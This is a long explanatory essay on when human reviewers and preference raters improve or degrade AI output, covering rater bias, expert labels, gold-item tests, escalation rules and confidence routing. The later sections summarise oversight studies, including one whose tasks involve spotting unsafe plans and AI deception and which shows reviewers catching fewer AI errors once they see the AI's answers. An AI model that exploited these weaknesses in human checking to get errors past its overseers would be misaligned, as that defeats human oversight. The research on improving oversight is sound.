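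Other explanations are about effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as an AI improves, motivating people to check it becomes more expensive. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a firm can't see whether a worker checks an output carefully, so it pays a bonus whenever the final output is right. A careful check takes effort that the worker values at $1, and it repairs 60% of errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus from 90% to 96%, so the bonus has to be about $17 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking raises the chance only from 99% to 99.6%. The bonus then has to be about $167, and the firm pays it on almost every output. The firm may reasonably decide to skip the checks, or even to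 choose a less reliable AI.

This theory predicts that underpaid reviewers approve whatever they see, so quality falls back to the AI-only baseline but no further. It therefore explains false acceptances but not harmful corrections. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the better AI more often, as the theory predicts, but most of their shortfall came from overruling correct answers. The professionals who rewrote good memos also did more work than their pay required.

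Evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first but only 12% by the second year, while the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is too blunt a measure to reveal a modest rise in wrong diagnoses. Comparing the accepted flags with an independent reading would help distinguish these explanations.

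### Expecting too much of a larger model

People may also check too little because they overestimate the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper by Anyan Qi and Mengxin Wang, shows how this overestimation could cause a worker's total output to fall when the AI improves. In the paper, a worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then checks and corrects the result. Spending less time on each project lets the worker take on more projects but lowers the chance of fixing the AI's errors.

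A better model never lowers the number of successful projects if the worker judges the AI correctly. But a worker who overestimates the AI can respond to each improvement by cutting checking more than the model's accuracy justifies. In the following example, a worker has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. Under the paper's formula, an hour of work on a project that the AI got wrong fixes it 63% of the time.

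| | AI succeeds alone | Worker believes | Hours per project after set-up | Projects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 1.15 | 47 | 32 |
| Smaller model | 11% | 29% | 0.61 | 62 | 32 |
| Larger model | 20% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Larger model, judged correctly | 20% | 20% | 0.81 | 55 | 36 |

The worker who overestimates the larger model stops checking and completes fewer successful projects than someone with no AI. A worker who judged the same model correctly would complete more. Underestimating the AI is less damaging in this theory because better models still increase output, even though the worker wastes time on needless checks.

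Qi and Wang's formula, like Bastani and Cachon's argument, leaves out harmful corrections, so in it a project's chance of success can't fall below the AI's own. The formula therefore can't explain why people made the best memos worse, if they did.

It fits the BCG brand case better, because the training in using GPT-4 may have raised consultants' expectations of the tool. Measuring those expectations before the task would have tested this directly.

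### Outsiders, weaker reviewers and hurried reviewers

A reviewer can be outside the field, less capable than the model, or short of time or incentive. These problems don't always occur together, so calling all of these people non-experts is imprecise.

The physicians who answered dermatology questions knew medicine but were weaker than the model at the task. The consultants in the brand case also knew their field and were no weaker than the model, yet they did worse after seeing GPT-4's answer. The readers in the training-for-approval experiment were competent but short of time.

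The meta-analysis suggests that being weaker than the model matters more than lacking the title of expert. Results differed greatly depending on whether the person or the AI was stronger, but the average loss was −0.23 both in experiments with experts and in those with non-experts. These equal losses don't show that expertise is useless, because researchers tend to give experts harder tasks, and experts may also have faced stronger AI systems. But a job title is a poor guide to whether someone will improve an AI's work, and as models get better, more specialists will be weaker than the AI they review.

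A reviewer's distance from the field could still do harm of its own. A weak copywriter might make random mistakes, but the technologists at IG reportedly made consistent ones because they applied the standards of technical writing. A reviewer like them could score as well as a weak copywriter when writing unaided and still do more damage to a good draft.

Lack of incentive has less support as a general cause. The recruiters and the memo writers could earn more for good work, and the bonus in the emissions experiment had little effect. Lack of time is a more convincing explanation for the hurried readers, although their experiment had no group with more time to read.

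No experiment in the table varied all three. IG compared people at different distances, Merali and Dell'Acqua each varied the AI, and Beck and colleagues varied the bonus. A better test would recruit insiders and outsiders who score equally well unaided, give them drafts from weaker and stronger models, and vary how long they have to edit. If the outsiders still did more damage to the drafts, distance would matter apart from skill.

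## Choosing annotators for preference training and checking their labels

Suppose a developer collects preference labels on pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong but more fluent. A rater notices the error 30% of the time and then picks the right answer. The other 70% of the time, the rater goes by style and picks the fluent answer in four cases out of five. The share of labels that are right is

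0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Having several people label each pair and taking the majority verdict makes the labels less accurate here. If the raters judge independently, a majority of 11 is right only about 34% of the time.

| Errors each rater notices | One label right | Majority of 11 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 34% | 11% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 90% | over 99.9% |

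Extra raters help when the typical rater is right more often than not. If most raters lean towards a fluent but wrong answer, a larger panel is more likely to choose it.

Feeding every label into the reward model, without taking a majority first, doesn't avoid the problem. Statisticians call the formula in the first section, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer, the Bradley–Terry model. To fit it, the developer looks for the scores that make the collected labels most likely. With many labels on pairs like these, the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score comes out at

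ln(0.44 / 0.56) ≈ −0.24

The wrong answer therefore scores higher. Under the idealised training formula given earlier, a training pressure of β = 10 would multiply the model's odds of giving the wrong answer by about 11.

Developers can improve such labels by finding raters who notice more errors or by reducing the influence of style. If a rater who sees no error picks the fluent answer with probability b, more than half the labels are right once raters notice more than 1 − 1/(2b) of the errors. This threshold is 37.5% when b is 0.8 and about 17% when b is 0.6.

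### How many errors do lay raters notice?

The 30% in the example may be too high. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in language models' answers and encouraged them to look facts up. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves, about 60 in each of five styles. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

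| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. These percentages are rough, because the researchers used a small sample and were checking their own hypothesis. Assertive answers, where the crowdworkers missed the largest share of errors, also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68).

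The models in that study are old, and so are those in the cleanest comparison of lay and expert raters, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). In it, crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. The translations came from a 2020 machine translation competition and included some by people.

From Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh. The crowdworkers' favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. From English to German, the professionals scored the best human translation 1.2 points above the best machine translation, but the crowdworkers scored it only 0.2 points above. The crowdworkers also marked down a deliberately loose human translation that the professionals preferred to every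 machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to rate. Three professionals scored each sentence, compared with one crowdworker. More crowdworker ratings would reduce noise but would not remove any preference for literal translations.

Expert and lay ratings are easier to compare when both groups use the same scale. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a small study of medical answers, found that five physicians distinguished between three chatbots that ten lay people rated much alike. But the physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness and ease of understanding, so the results may differ simply because the two groups answered different questions.

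In a newer study of emotional support, *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They studied endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's interpretation of events or judgment of other people. Endorsement can sound like ordinary sympathy, but it may entrench a mistaken grievance.

Two clinically trained annotators and 94 members of the public looked for endorsement in the replies. The lay majority marked 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both clinical annotators had marked, although the form asked about endorsement directly. The model endorsed more when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist, but lay raters found the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Labels based on helpfulness would therefore do little to discourage endorsement.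 Chi and colleagues did not test whether endorsement harms people.

Raters can miss many errors and still choose the better answer if it is much better than the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about drug treatment, one by a physician and one by a chatbot. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Yet each of them preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, so the beginner's preference labels would have been almost as good as the expert's. A beginner's labels are less likely to be this good when both answers come from the same strong model, because the difference may be a single subtle error.

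### Experts in what?

People with a relevant job can't necessarily judge every property of an answer. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 software developers to choose between pairs of programs. One program in each pair was more correct, faster or more secure than the other. The researchers determined which by running tests, counting processor instructions or using a security analyser.

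Three developers spent a combined 23.4 minutes judging each pair, but their majority verdict still failed on 15.1% to 40.3% of pairs, depending on the property. They judged correctness better than AI models of the time, but speed and security worse. None reported low confidence on any of the three properties. An AI developer who needs security labels should therefore hire security specialists or run the analyser.

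Fiction poses a different problem because no test can establish which passage is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The judges were 28 people who had, or were studying for, a master's degree in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers. They chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The first row of the table shows the study's odds ratios converted into percentages.

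| AI passages | Trained writers preferred the AI's writing | General readers preferred the AI's writing |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompted model | about 27% | about 57% |
| From a model also trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

With prompted models, the two groups' preferences would have trained an AI in opposite directions. The trained writers disliked text that software could recognise as AI-written, partly because it contained more clichés, while the general readers did not mind. The trained writers preferred the AI's writing once the model had been trained on the author's books, so they weren't simply hostile to AI. But they had also written the human passages (nobody judged their own), so they may have favoured the conventions they were taught.

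General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better written. Overall, they slightly preferred the AI's prose, whereas random labels would have averaged out at 50%. A reward model could learn this preference quite well from thousands of judgments.

### Whom the laboratories hire

In December 2024, Google changed the rules for contractors who rated answers from its Gemini models. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Previously, they could skip a prompt if they lacked "crucial expertise" for it. For example, someone with no scientific background could skip a question about cardiology. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the new guideline read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

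In Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), Google responded that it asked raters to judge only the parts they understood, which could include formatting. It also said that their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but helped measure how well its systems worked. If so, bad ratings would mislead Google about Gemini's quality rather than train the model on errors. A non-expert's rating of formatting can be useful if the rating form keeps it separate from any judgment of whether, for example, an answer about cardiology is correct.

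xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, moved in the other direction in September 2025. It laid off about 500 of its 1,500 annotators, mostly generalists, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. The company said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) gives the pay for its tutors as $45 to $100 an hour. Less than a year later, xAI paused specialist hiring for Grok, as Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports. Neither the expansion nor the pause is evidence about whether specialists' labels made Grok better.

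Recruiters may also accept a degree in place of knowledge of the topic. The Christian Science Monitor describes contractors sending floods of LinkedIn messages to people whose profiles mentioned writing, editing or a humanities PhD. An anthropologist may be an excellent judge of an essay's argument but is a non-expert reviewer of an answer about heart drugs.

### How much still depends on human preferences?

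Developers can replace or supplement human preference labels with automatic checks, such as running a program against tests, or with AI feedback, in which another AI model compares the answers. They can also write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and have people or models score each answer against it. Laboratories rarely publish how much they use each method, so outsiders can't say how much of a leading model's training in 2026 depends on human preferences. News about hiring specialists is weak evidence, because they may write rubrics or test questions instead of choosing between answers.

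Automatic checks aren't swayed by style, but they exist only for some tasks and cover only what their designer thought of. AI feedback is available for almost any task, but it can reproduce lay raters' mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three AI judges on comparisons labelled by both crowdworkers and experts. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. They also reversed their verdict in 24% to 45% of cases when the two answers were swapped.

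In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an AI judge agreed with lay people 80% of the time on questions about diet and mental health, more often than it agreed with specialists in those fields. Telling it to act as an expert brought it somewhat closer to the specialists and reduced its agreement with lay people to 76%. AI judges may also favour AI writing. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that AI judges were more likely to overrate code written by AI than code written by people. When the judges approved faulty programs, the most common reason was that they had missed a bug.

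AI judges did better in the study of emotional support. The two judges Chi and colleagues used agreed with the clinical annotators' average ratings of endorsement much more closely than the average lay rater did (0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). The lay raters used a simplified version of the same rubric, so the rubric alone doesn't explain the difference. Replacing the lay raters with AI judges would probably have improved the labels for this task, but knowing that required the clinical annotators' ratings.

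### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Developers often judge labels by how much the raters agree, because they can measure agreement without knowing the right answers. But raters who share a bias can agree often and still be wrong. Suppose the more fluent answer in each pair contains an error, and raters notice the error only 5% of the time and otherwise pick the fluent answer 95% of the time. About 10% of their labels are then right, yet any two raters agree on 82% of pairs.

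Cohen's kappa is a common refinement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The correction can be large. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but chance would have produced 74.7% agreement, so a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.379.

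Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but raters who make the same mistakes can still score high. If the fluent answer appears first in half of the pairs, the raters who are right 10% of the time still have a kappa of 0.65, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The legal study rebuilt its preference labels using the other models' judgments, and only 1.2% of the preferences reversed. This is good evidence that the labels don't depend on one model's quirks, but it can't rule out a misreading of the law that all four models share.

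Low agreement scores can also mislead. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on most answers from two weak models, but their kappa was lower because nearly all of those answers were wrong, which raises the agreement expected by chance. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers who labelled hate speech on TikTok had a modest average kappa of 0.47 with one another. But an expert who relabelled 120 items without seeing their labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the labellers were unanimous.

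Most competent speakers of a language can recognise much of its hate speech, so the crowd's errors seem to have been largely individual slips, which a majority vote removes. Unanimity there was a good sign that a label was correct. In this section's opening example, by contrast, three raters who all agree are right only a third of the time. A developer can't tell from the agreement figures alone whether unanimous labels are likely to be right.

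A stable ranking of models is weak evidence that the labels are sound. Jha compared crowd and expert labels on 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, yet both sets of labels ranked six AI models in the same order, because the disagreements largely cancelled out in each model's average. With ten models, the same disagreements would probably have changed the order. A reward model learns from the individual comparisons, and Jha conjectures that it would inherit the disagreements, but did not test this.

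### A procedure for testing labels

Developers need some comparisons with known answers to check whether labels are accurate. The following steps would reveal the problems described above.

1. Include gold items in which the wrong answer is the more fluent one. Ordinary gold items mostly test attention. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), for example, workers had to get six of seven questions right to qualify and then met one known item for every four summaries. Hosking and colleagues used a similar check, in which one answer belonged to a different question. Their crowdworkers passed it over 97% of the time but still missed most factual errors. For a harder test, a specialist can change one fact in a right answer and then polish the wrong version. In other items, the right answer should be the fluent one, or raters will learn to distrust good writing.

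2. Have specialists label a random sample of ordinary comparisons. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. The specialists should not see the other raters' labels or know who wrote the answers, since the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study marked AI answers down when they knew the source. A sample of 120, as in the hate speech study, has a margin of error of about 6 points if the true accuracy is near 88%.

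3. Let raters abstain without losing pay. In the opening example, suppose that raters skip half of the pairs in which they see no error. The remaining labels are right 57% of the time instead of 44%, so the reward model now favours the right answer. The developer loses 35% of the labels and can send those pairs to specialists.

4. Ask about correctness and style separately, and preferably ask different people. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, nonspecialists judged only whether an answer addressed the question and was useful in practice, while cardiologists also judged its accuracy and reasoning. The developer can then prefer the more correct answer and use style to decide between equally correct ones.

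5. Report accuracy for each topic. If raters are right on 80% of everyday questions and 44% of medical ones, and a tenth of the questions are medical, their overall accuracy is a respectable 76%. The reward model may still learn to prefer wrong medical answers.

6. Keep every rater's individual labels. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models, because it contains only combined scores. Individual labels show whether a few raters or nearly all of them fail the gold items. The developer can replace a few careless raters, but if nearly everyone fails, the task needs different people or a different question.

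A test needs roughly 260 gold judgments on a topic to distinguish raters who are right 44% of the time from raters who are guessing. A developer can spread these judgments across many raters, because the test is meant to measure the bias they share. Judging one rater's accuracy takes many more gold items than most raters would ever see.

Letting raters abstain works only if they know when they can't judge reliably. The software developers who never reported low confidence would probably have skipped few pairs. AI raters seem to have the same problem, since they seldom abstained in the German clinical study. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the medical experts who checked an AI judge could discard unclear or invalid questions, and each set of 200 answers came with 15 control items. Such control items can show whether people discard the right questions.

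Asking for separate ratings of correctness and style may also fail if the same person gives both. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers were more likely to call an answer's facts wrong when it answered the wrong question, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy independently of the request. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors scored chatbots' answers differently for accuracy than for other qualities, while relatives of young patients gave similar scores for every quality. People who can't check an answer's accuracy may rate it by their general impression.

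Gold items can influence raters as well as test them. Some employers train raters by showing them the right answer after each gold item. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites evidence that this can improve the work but can also bias it towards the examples chosen. Raters who have just seen five errors about drug doses may look for dose errors and overlook a wrong diagnosis. A developer who gives this feedback should keep a second set of gold items hidden for measurement.

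Statistical methods can partly replace gold items by giving careless raters less weight. *REALM* (2026) compares several ways of training on labels from unreliable people, including the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's typical errors from the pattern of disagreement. In the opening example, however, a rater who noticed every error would disagree with most of the others. Without gold items, a method based on consensus could easily give that rater the least weight.

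### The price of expert labels

Experts are expensive. At the rates xAI advertised, the 23.4 minutes that three developers spent on each pair of programs would cost between $18 and $39, and a training set may need many thousands of comparisons. But experts don't have to label everything. Suppose specialists notice 90% of the errors in the opening example and, when they miss one, choose by style like everyone else, making their labels right 92% of the time. If slightly more than one label in eight came from a specialist, more than half of all the labels would be right, and the reward model would begin to favour the right answer. A strong preference for it would require a larger share of specialist labels.

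The developer can also save money by using specialists only on topics where gold items show that lay raters do badly. Specialists might check hate speech labels occasionally but provide every label on drug interactions. For judging programs, a good set of tests would often be cheaper and more accurate than either group.

### Experts who disagree

Experts also often disagree. The two experts who labelled each comparison in Jha's data gave different labels 50.1% of the time, though in some of these cases one expert probably chose a winner and the other called a tie. The clinical annotators in the emotional support study had a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement, and Freitag and colleagues found that some professional translators were much stricter than others. Treating one expert's verdict as the truth will therefore bring that person's habits into the training data.

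Disagreement is less damaging than shared bias, however. If each expert is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts will disagree on 42% of pairs, but a majority of five will be right on 84%. The lay raters described earlier agreed on 82% of pairs but were right on 10%. Experts have less of an advantage when they share a prejudice of their own, such as a dislike of prose that sounds like AI. Hiding the source of the text removes only part of this prejudice, because experts may recognise the style.

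The strongest reason to limit experts' role is that expertise can't settle some questions. Trained writers can identify a cliché, but their dislike of it doesn't make a general reader wrong to enjoy it. A developer could reasonably use different raters for a model that writes for literary magazines and one that writes bedtime stories. When a question depends on values, the developer needs raters from among the people the answers will affect, and a professional qualification doesn't justify giving any of them more votes.

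Many comparisons mix questions that lay people can answer with questions that need an expert. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from lawyers. They can judge whether the advice was clear and answered their concern, but a lawyer has to judge whether acting on it would lose them the case.

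Judgments about emotional support are harder to divide between clinicians and other raters. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. Clinicians can identify a reply that endorses the writer's account and explain the risks, but people may still reasonably want a chatbot that takes their side. Showing raters the clinicians' assessment before they choose would at least make that preference informed.

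## Deciding who reviews AI output and what they may change

The example reviewer in the first section lowered a model's accuracy from 95% to 92.4%. An organisation could still be right to keep that reviewer, because the calculation counted every error equally. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. Of these, 49 are ordinary errors that each cause one unit of harm, and one is a severe error, such as a lethal drug dose, that causes 500. Without review, the errors cause 549 units of harm.

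The reviewer fixes 42% of the ordinary errors, leaving about 28, but also introduces errors into 5% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 47.5 ordinary errors. If the reviewer stops 60% of severe errors, their average cost falls from 500 to 200. The total cost is then about 276, half the cost without review, although more outputs are wrong.

The saving comes entirely from catching the severe error. On everything else, the reviewer adds about 27 units of cost per 1,000 outputs, so review is worthwhile only if a severe error costs at least 45 times as much as an ordinary one. If severe errors occurred once in 10,000 outputs, review would barely break even. A reviewer who doesn't know the field may catch fewer than 60% of severe errors. In the emissions experiment, reviewers caught only 31% of the values that broke the rules. At that rate the total would be about 421, still well below the 549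 without review.

The example also assumes that the reviewer never creates a severe error. If just over 1% of the spoiled outputs contained severe errors, the review would do as much harm as good.

### Editing, stopping or escalating

Reviewers can't spoil correct outputs if they aren't allowed to change them. Suppose the reviewer may only pass doubtful outputs to a specialist, who leaves correct outputs alone and repairs the same share of errors as before. This removes the 47.5 units for spoiled outputs and lowers the total to 228, before adding the specialist's time. If the reviewer flags the 47.5 correct outputs they would otherwise have spoiled and 60% of the errors, the specialist has 77.5 cases to check.

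| What the reviewer may do | Cost of each specialist check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 549 |
| Edit | – | 276 |
| Escalate | 0.2 | 244 |
| Escalate | 1 | 306 |

Escalating costs less than editing as long as each check costs less than about 0.6 units. Reviewers may flag more outputs when someone else has to do the work, but at 0.2 units per check, escalating would still be cheaper even if they flagged a fifth of the correct outputs. They may also flag too few if escalating takes too much effort. In the emissions experiment, people rejected fewer values when they had to supply a correction, so reviewers should be able to escalate with one click and no explanation.

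A non-specialist can veto an output, which means blocking it without replacing it. Vetoes suit a system that sends marketing emails better than one that answers emergency calls, where blocking an answer could itself be a severe error.

Editing still makes sense where the reviewer knows something the AI does not. An organisation can let reviewers edit only those parts of the output. For example, an account manager could correct errors in the account of a client's history but would have to escalate a doubt about tax law.

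### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

None of the experiments described so far gave some reviewers the power to edit and others only the power to escalate. The closest evidence comes from Berger and colleagues, who used their ten datasets to calculate what would have happened under an arrangement they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

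In all ten datasets, this arrangement was more accurate than taking AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person, who had no earlier view to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people adopted correct advice that contradicted them.

The gain over the AI alone is much less clear. Averaged across datasets, the arrangement would introduce errors in about 6% of all cases and correct them in another 6%, leaving accuracy at 77%, the same as the AI alone. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. These figures were calculated from judgments that people had already made alone, so nobody has shown that staff would work as carefully if they knew a colleague would settle any disagreement.

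The arrangement also has a weakness that matters in the drug-dose example. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did almost 12 points worse than people taking advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. An organisation that mainly fears severe errors shouldn't let a tie-break release the output. It could instead hold every output on which the person and the AI disagree until a specialist has looked at it.

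With a strong second person as tie-breaker, the weakest third of people did 17 points better than they did with AI advice, but with a weak one they did slightly worse. Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, a hospital or law firm would get the most from its scarce senior staff by using them in that role.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that seeing an AI's answers makes people less useful as a check on it. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans or AI deception. Some worked alone, while others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet or worked through smaller questions that Gemini had usually already answered.

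| | Rated alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Spotted a detailed unsafe plan (Sonnet's help) | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Spotted a detailed unsafe plan (Gemini's help) | 89.7% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved, because the assisted raters were right more often when the AI was right. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would have missed the change. On one deception task, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three answers was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Shi and colleagues warn that they did not randomly assign people to the conditions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

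### Sending people only some of the cases

Another way to limit harmful corrections is to give people only the cases in which they are likely to beat the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study in amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems that may outperform them. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed.

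The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers picked 0.62 as one of the best-performing cut-offs on these same sentences, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

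They then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing people only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked best. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority verdicts from people who had this evidence.

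Practice may explain part of that last gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more practised raters working without any help reached 90.3% in combination with the AI. The evidence no longer made a clear difference to them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Routing by confidence has worked much less well elsewhere. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, applied it to 1,586 questions that ranged from graduate-level science to detecting lies. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and routing raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Routing had more room to help in Shi and colleagues' study, where people were right and Sonnet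 wrong on 12.7% of items. A perfect router would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, but the best routing rules they found averaged 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, people or Sonnet.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checker benefited from having confidence that closely tracked its accuracy and from people being able to look up the facts themselves. A deployer can check for both advantages before relying on routing, by having people and the AI answer a few hundred cases separately and comparing their accuracy at each level of confidence.

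Even when routing works, reviewers don't see the errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the Google DeepMind experiment, more than half of the AI's mistakes were in sentences that no person would have checked. If the AI gives a lethal dose with high confidence, no reviewer will catch it. High-stakes cases should therefore go to a person regardless of the AI's confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

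A second AI model could do some of this checking more cheaply, but it is more likely than a person to share the first model's mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other (a correlation of 0.60) than either model's did with people's (0.41). Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have reached 74.9%, about three points less than always choosing the better of a model's answer and people's.

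### Can an AI help non-experts check its own answers?

Researchers have long hoped that people could judge answers beyond their own knowledge if the AI argued both sides or told them what to check. In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who questioned a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The improvement may have come from many people answering what they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it can't improve on the AI's own answers once the AI knows everything the person does.

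Recchia and colleagues ran two studies using questions that few participants could answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first study, 192 people recruited on Prolific answered four questions each:

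1. They gave their own answer and how likely they thought it was to be right.
2. Half of them read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer.
3. Everyone questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, with advice on how to cross-examine it.
4. They gave a final answer and a new probability.

Participants spent about seven minutes on each question. Half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI imitating their way of questioning did much better on new questions. Nobody earned it, and knowing about the bonus made no significant difference.

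People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the chatbot, significantly below the chatbot's own 75%. After talking to it, they correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that it had got wrong when asked directly. Together with their overall score, this implies that they corrected about 38% of its wrong answers and overturned about 18% of its right ones. By the break-even rule, their changes would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 68% of the time.

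Those who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not, a difference that chance could explain. But they did clearly better on the questions the AI had got wrong. In the drug-dose example, a safeguard that works only when the AI is wrong would be very valuable. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it rests on one question per person. Jain and colleagues showed their raters opposing arguments about a sentence, but accuracy did not improve, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the raters may have ignored the arguments.

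The 72 conversations also show what a successful check looked like. In 40 of them, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

The second study included 106 British freelancers, hired through Upwork, who had done well enough in a shorter version. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and received $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

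| Group | People | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | about half of 106 | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and points to check | about half of 106 | 73% |
| No AI | 10 | 73% |

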